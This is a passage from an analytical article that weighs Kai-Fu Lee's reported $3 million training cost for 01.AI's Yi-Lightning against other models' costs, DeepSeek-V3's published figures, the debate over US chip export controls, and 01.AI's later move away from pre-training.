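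In 2022, OpenAI had fewer advanced models to generate training examples and fewer tested designs to copy. When Lee compares the two models' costs, he therefore counts the benefits of building a model later as savings by 01.AI.

### Comparisons with models from 2024

The most direct comparison would be with GPT-4o, which Yi-Lightning matched on the Arena. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but it inferred this from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried the method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true figure. The method tends to overestimate the compute used to train efficient models, so it is a poor way to measure how much more efficient Yi-Lightning was.

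Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, is a better choice because its developer has given a rough cost. Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that it cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $50 million, it is 7 to 17 times Lee's $3 million. Amodei did not say which stages of training he was counting. Claude also scored five to seven points higher than Yi-Lightning on three of the four tests.

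Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, was trained with a well-documented 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 35 percent utilisation, that would take about 30 million H100-hours, or roughly $60 million at $2 per hour, which is 20 times Lee's figure. Llama did better than Yi-Lightning on three tests, two of them narrowly, and much worse in mathematics. Much of the difference in cost comes from Meta's decision not to use a mixture of experts.

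The gap is much smaller against Chinese competitors. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released a month before Yi-Lightning, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three to four times as much as Yi-Lightning, and scored higher on three of the four tests. At equal chip prices, DeepSeek-V2.5 would have cost about as much to train as a 30-day run of Yi-Lightning.

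## What the claim was taken to show about chip controls, before and after DeepSeek

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, largely to slow the country's progress in AI, and tightened the rules a year later. In late 2024, several writers took Lee's figure as a sign that the restrictions had failed, or had even made Chinese engineers more efficient, since a Chinese start-up seemed able to match GPT-4o's popularity with 2,000 GPUs.

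### How writers used the claim

Lee encouraged this reading. On the Riyadh panel, he said the first problem a Chinese company faces is limited access to GPUs under US regulations. Tom's Hardware opened its article by saying that Chinese companies have to innovate because they cannot get tens of thousands of advanced GPUs. TechRadar presented Yi-Lightning as an example of "Chinese ingenuity" overcoming the export ban. In October, Benzinga's *OpenAI's Chinese Cousins Alibaba, And ByteDance Are Slashing AI Costs* had already summarised the Financial Times report under a headline about defying sanctions.

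Few policy analysts took up the claim, but the writer Matt Hampton did. In *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (2025), he used Yi-Lightning to ask whether better algorithms could undermine the controls. His answer depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep China behind the United States, efficient Chinese models matter less, because American developers become more efficient too. But if the aim is to keep China from reaching some dangerous level of ability, every gain in efficiency brings that level closer, even with a fixed supply of chips. Hampton also gave a reason to doubt that efficiency can make up for a shortage of chips indefinitely: researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

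Named sceptics were just as rare. Anton Shilov questioned the arithmetic in Tom's Hardware, and Hampton warned that details about Yi-Lightning were scarce and that a single ranking can mislead. Shilov also recalled Lee saying a year earlier that 01.AI had enough GPUs for its plans, which raises the question of whether the company had been short of chips.

### Where 01.AI got its chips

In November 2023, Lee told Bloomberg that 01.AI had bought enough Nvidia chips for about 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban*. The company had started building this reserve against a shortage earlier that year, partly with money borrowed from Lee's investment firm, because "we felt we had to", as ABC17 News' *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements* quotes him. The reserve was meant to last until about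 May 2025, a period that included Yi-Lightning's production run.

The chip reserve is hard to reconcile with Lee's statement in January 2025 that 01.AI owned no GPUs. A cloud provider may have held the chips for the company, or 01.AI may have transferred them by then, but both explanations are guesses.

It is also unclear which chips they were. *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024) quotes Lee as saying that 01.AI trained its models on H100s "legally brought into China". But *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that the H100 has never been legally available there. Lee founded 01.AI in May 2023, seven months after the first controls, so it could not have stocked up on H100s beforehand. It could have bought H800s legally until October 2023.

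Lee may have been using "H100" loosely for Nvidia's whole Hopper generation. Amodei admits in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* to making the same mistake about DeepSeek's chips. That explanation isn't fully satisfactory, because Rai lists H100s and H800s separately and reports that Alibaba supplied extra H100s.

### Why the run says little about the controls

Whichever explanation is right, a training run on these chips is weak evidence that the controls had failed. Export rules limit new purchases but let a company keep using the chips it already has. In June 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Chinese companies were using up their stockpiles. A model trained that year therefore shows what engineers could do with chips from before the rules tightened, but it is little evidence of what they could do once those chips were outdated or fully in use.

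The H800 also barely limited raw calculation. According to CSIS, the 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and left the processing power alone. US officials realised by December 2022 that H800 sales would defeat the purpose of the policy, but did not stop them until October 2023. If 01.AI used H800s, its run is evidence of that loophole, which the government had closed a year before Lee announced his model. If it used smuggled H100s, the problem was enforcement. A good model does not show in either case that restricting chips has no effect.

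The claim that scarcity made 01.AI efficient also needs more support, because some of the company's thrift was probably typical of any small company. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion, or 12 times the $250 million funding round that Alibaba led. 01.AI could not have bought that many even without US export controls. Lee acknowledged the money problem in Riyadh, noting that Chinese AI companies have lower valuations than American ones. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan likewise attributed Chinese start-ups' shortage of computing power to both export controls and limited capital.

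Lee was more cautious at the launch than much of the later coverage. He had put the gap between China and the United States at five months, the time between GPT-4o's release in May and the day Yi-Lightning passed it in the Arena ranking. When TMTPost asked how China could narrow that gap, he said that it would be very difficult and that he did not predict it, because others were training on 100,000 GPUs. He said that staying about six months behind would already be a good result, and that doing better might take an unprecedented algorithm. He was arguing that good engineering could keep a Chinese company from falling years behind, a much weaker claim than that the controls did not matter.

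### DeepSeek publishes a similar figure

In late December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives its training cost as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Of this, $5.328 million was for pre-training, $238,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and $10,000 for post-training. The total excludes earlier research and experiments, according to the report.

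The fairest comparison applies DeepSeek's $2 to both companies' pre-training:

| | Yi-Lightning, 30 days | Yi-Lightning, 45 days | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,048 |
| GPU-hours of pre-training | 1.44 million | 2.16 million | 2.66 million |
| Cost at $2 per hour | $2.9 million | $4.3 million | $5.3 million |

The two companies described training runs of similar size. DeepSeek's pre-training took about 54 days on almost the same number of chips. At the same hourly price per chip, it would cost only 23 percent more than a 45-day run of Yi-Lightning. Much of the difference between Lee's "over three million" and DeepSeek's $5.6 million could therefore come from the hourly price.

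DeepSeek's figure is much easier to check. Its engineers published the number of parameters the model uses on each token (37 billion) and the number of tokens in pre-training (14.8 trillion). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That works out to about 343 trillion operations per second on each GPU over 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 35 percent of a Hopper chip's 16-bit peak. A much higher result would have suggested that DeepSeek was understating its hours. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast, so the run was even further from the hardware's limit. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different method and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, roughly 10 percent below the reported total.

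DeepSeek also released the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone could count the parameters. Amodei points out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on, so part of the calculation still relies on DeepSeek's word. 01.AI published neither the parameter count nor the token count for Yi-Lightning, and it did not release the model's weights.

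### Why DeepSeek got the attention

Lee's claim of a low training cost had not caused a stir, and even DeepSeek-V3 drew mostly specialist interest at first. On 17 January 2025, Axios' *China's AI keeps getting better — and cheaper* (2025) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called DeepSeek's spending "a joke of a budget" and praised the engineering. Three days later, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons step by step before it answers. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day.

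DeepSeek gave people much more to react to than 01.AI had. V3 was stronger than Yi-Lightning, scoring 59.1 on the GPQA science questions against 50.9, and anyone could download it. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and Amodei suspects it attracted so much attention partly because users could read its reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's.

As the story spread, people applied DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost to more than V3, the only model it covers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that DeepSeek claimed to have trained both V3 and R1 on a tiny budget. People had also applied Lee's figure to more than it covered.

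### The dispute over cost and controls

Critics of DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure mostly accepted it as the cost of a training run but objected to how people used it. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis compared this to quoting the price of one component as the cost of a whole product. They believed that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs. They estimated total server spending at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million in operating costs.

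These estimates are a useful corrective, but $1.6 billion isn't the cost of V3 either. The two companies also used the machines for trading, serving customers and other research, and servers last for years. CSIS notes that the estimate of the fleet relies on anonymous industry sources. CSIS and Patel and colleagues both say the $5.6 million covers only pre-training, but DeepSeek's breakdown also includes small sums for later stages.

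Amodei took the $5.6 million at face value and argued that it was unremarkable. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold each year, so a model as good as the American models of a year earlier should cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be weaker than those models, which he thought accounted for another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would be on trend. He thought DeepSeek had at best kept up with the trend, but that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to achieve the expected cost reduction.

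Amodei argued that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He expected the most powerful systems of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips, costing tens of billions of dollars, and thought smuggling on that scale would be very hard to hide. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had campaigned for stricter controls, so he had an interest in this conclusion. His point about scale is still sound, and it applies even more strongly to 01.AI's 2,000 GPUs.

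The opposing view was that the controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation." On this view, the shortage of chips forces Chinese engineers to find better methods, while American companies have so many that they have little reason to use them carefully. China will still have those methods when it eventually makes its own advanced chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised a more guarded version by John Bansemer and Kyle Miller, who thought that limits on computing had likely led to some of DeepSeek's innovations.

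Good evidence supports the guarded version. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow links. They scheduled the training so that chips exchanged data while calculating, and the exchange added almost no time. No evidence as specific connects the controls to Yi-Lightning. 01.AI's best-documented savings were in inference, where a smaller cache cuts costs for any company, however many chips it has.

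CSIS rejected the stronger version of the argument. It pointed out that every leading developer was already pursuing efficiency because it saves money, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed. The argument also leaves out how far Chinese companies might have got with more chips. Because Nvidia could not meet demand, any chips it sold to China would have left fewer for customers elsewhere, mostly in the United States.

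The heads of the two Chinese companies also disagreed. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in July 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Lee said in a March 2025 Bloomberg interview, transcribed in NetEase's *彭博社对话李开复*, that DeepSeek had "benefited from having less resources", because having so few GPUs forced it to make them ten times as effective. Liang's testimony carries more weight, since he was describing his own company and had little reason to complain about a shortage that was helping him.

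The argument that scarcity helped persisted into August 2026, when Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* credited the controls with forcing DeepSeek to get the most out of its H800s. It quoted Lee on how much less Chinese companies spend, but its main example was DeepSeek.

### Later low-cost claims

Other Chinese developers also became associated with low cost figures, which should be read with the same care. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a cost of about $530,000 for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax. That figure covers reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers, which ran for three weeks on 512 H800s. MiniMax had first continued the pre-training of an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The model uses 46 billion parameters per token, so this extra pre-training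 took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly as much as Yi-Lightning's entire run. At 35 percent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $3.3 million, six times the published figure. Training the original model was a further cost.

It is unclear what the unofficial $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking covers. DeepSeek's figure remains the most useful of these because its engineers stated the GPU hours, the price per hour and what was excluded together.

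### 01.AI gives up large models

At the launch of Yi-Lightning, Lee promised that 01.AI would "never abandon" pre-training. He sounded much less committed six weeks later, in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee on AI’s next frontier*, an interview from a conference in late November. He said that developers now had to spend ten times as much for incremental gains, which was not feasible for start-ups, and that he was among those who had focused too much on larger models the year before.

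By mid-December, 01.AI had told its pre-training and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them. Alibaba's model division made offers to members of the pre-training team, and the infrastructure team joined Alibaba Cloud. In January 2025, Lee told KrASIA that only technology giants could afford to train very large models. He said 01.AI would keep training smaller models, but none larger than Yi-Lightning.

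In March 2025, 01.AI launched a platform that adapts DeepSeek's models for businesses. Lee predicted in the Bloomberg interview that China would end up with three makers of large models: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, writes that Lee conceded the race after DeepSeek. DeepSeek's success probably made the retreat final, but the retreat began earlier, since 01.AI was already moving its teams before DeepSeek released V3.

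By late 2026, 01.AI was customising Chinese models with downloadable weights (DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM) for business customers and planning to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reports that state-backed investors had agreed to invest hundreds of millions of yuan. It also reports that 01.AI's public platform stopped offering model trials and developer access in September, which makes it harder to retest Yi-Lightning.

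A company able to train a leading model for $3 million could still have needed to stop, because a single run was never the main expense. 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was a little over 100 million yuan, or $14 million, so a production run at Lee's price would have cost between a fifth and a third of it. Renting 2,000 GPUs for the year would have cost more than twice the company's revenue, before it paid any staff. To stay within six months of OpenAI, it would also have had to keep training new models, probably larger ones.

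The retreat is therefore compatible with Lee's figure for one run. But it undermines his claim at the launch that neither funding nor chips would hold back China's six leading start-ups if they had the talent and determination, because within three months he was explaining that his own start-up could not afford to go any further.
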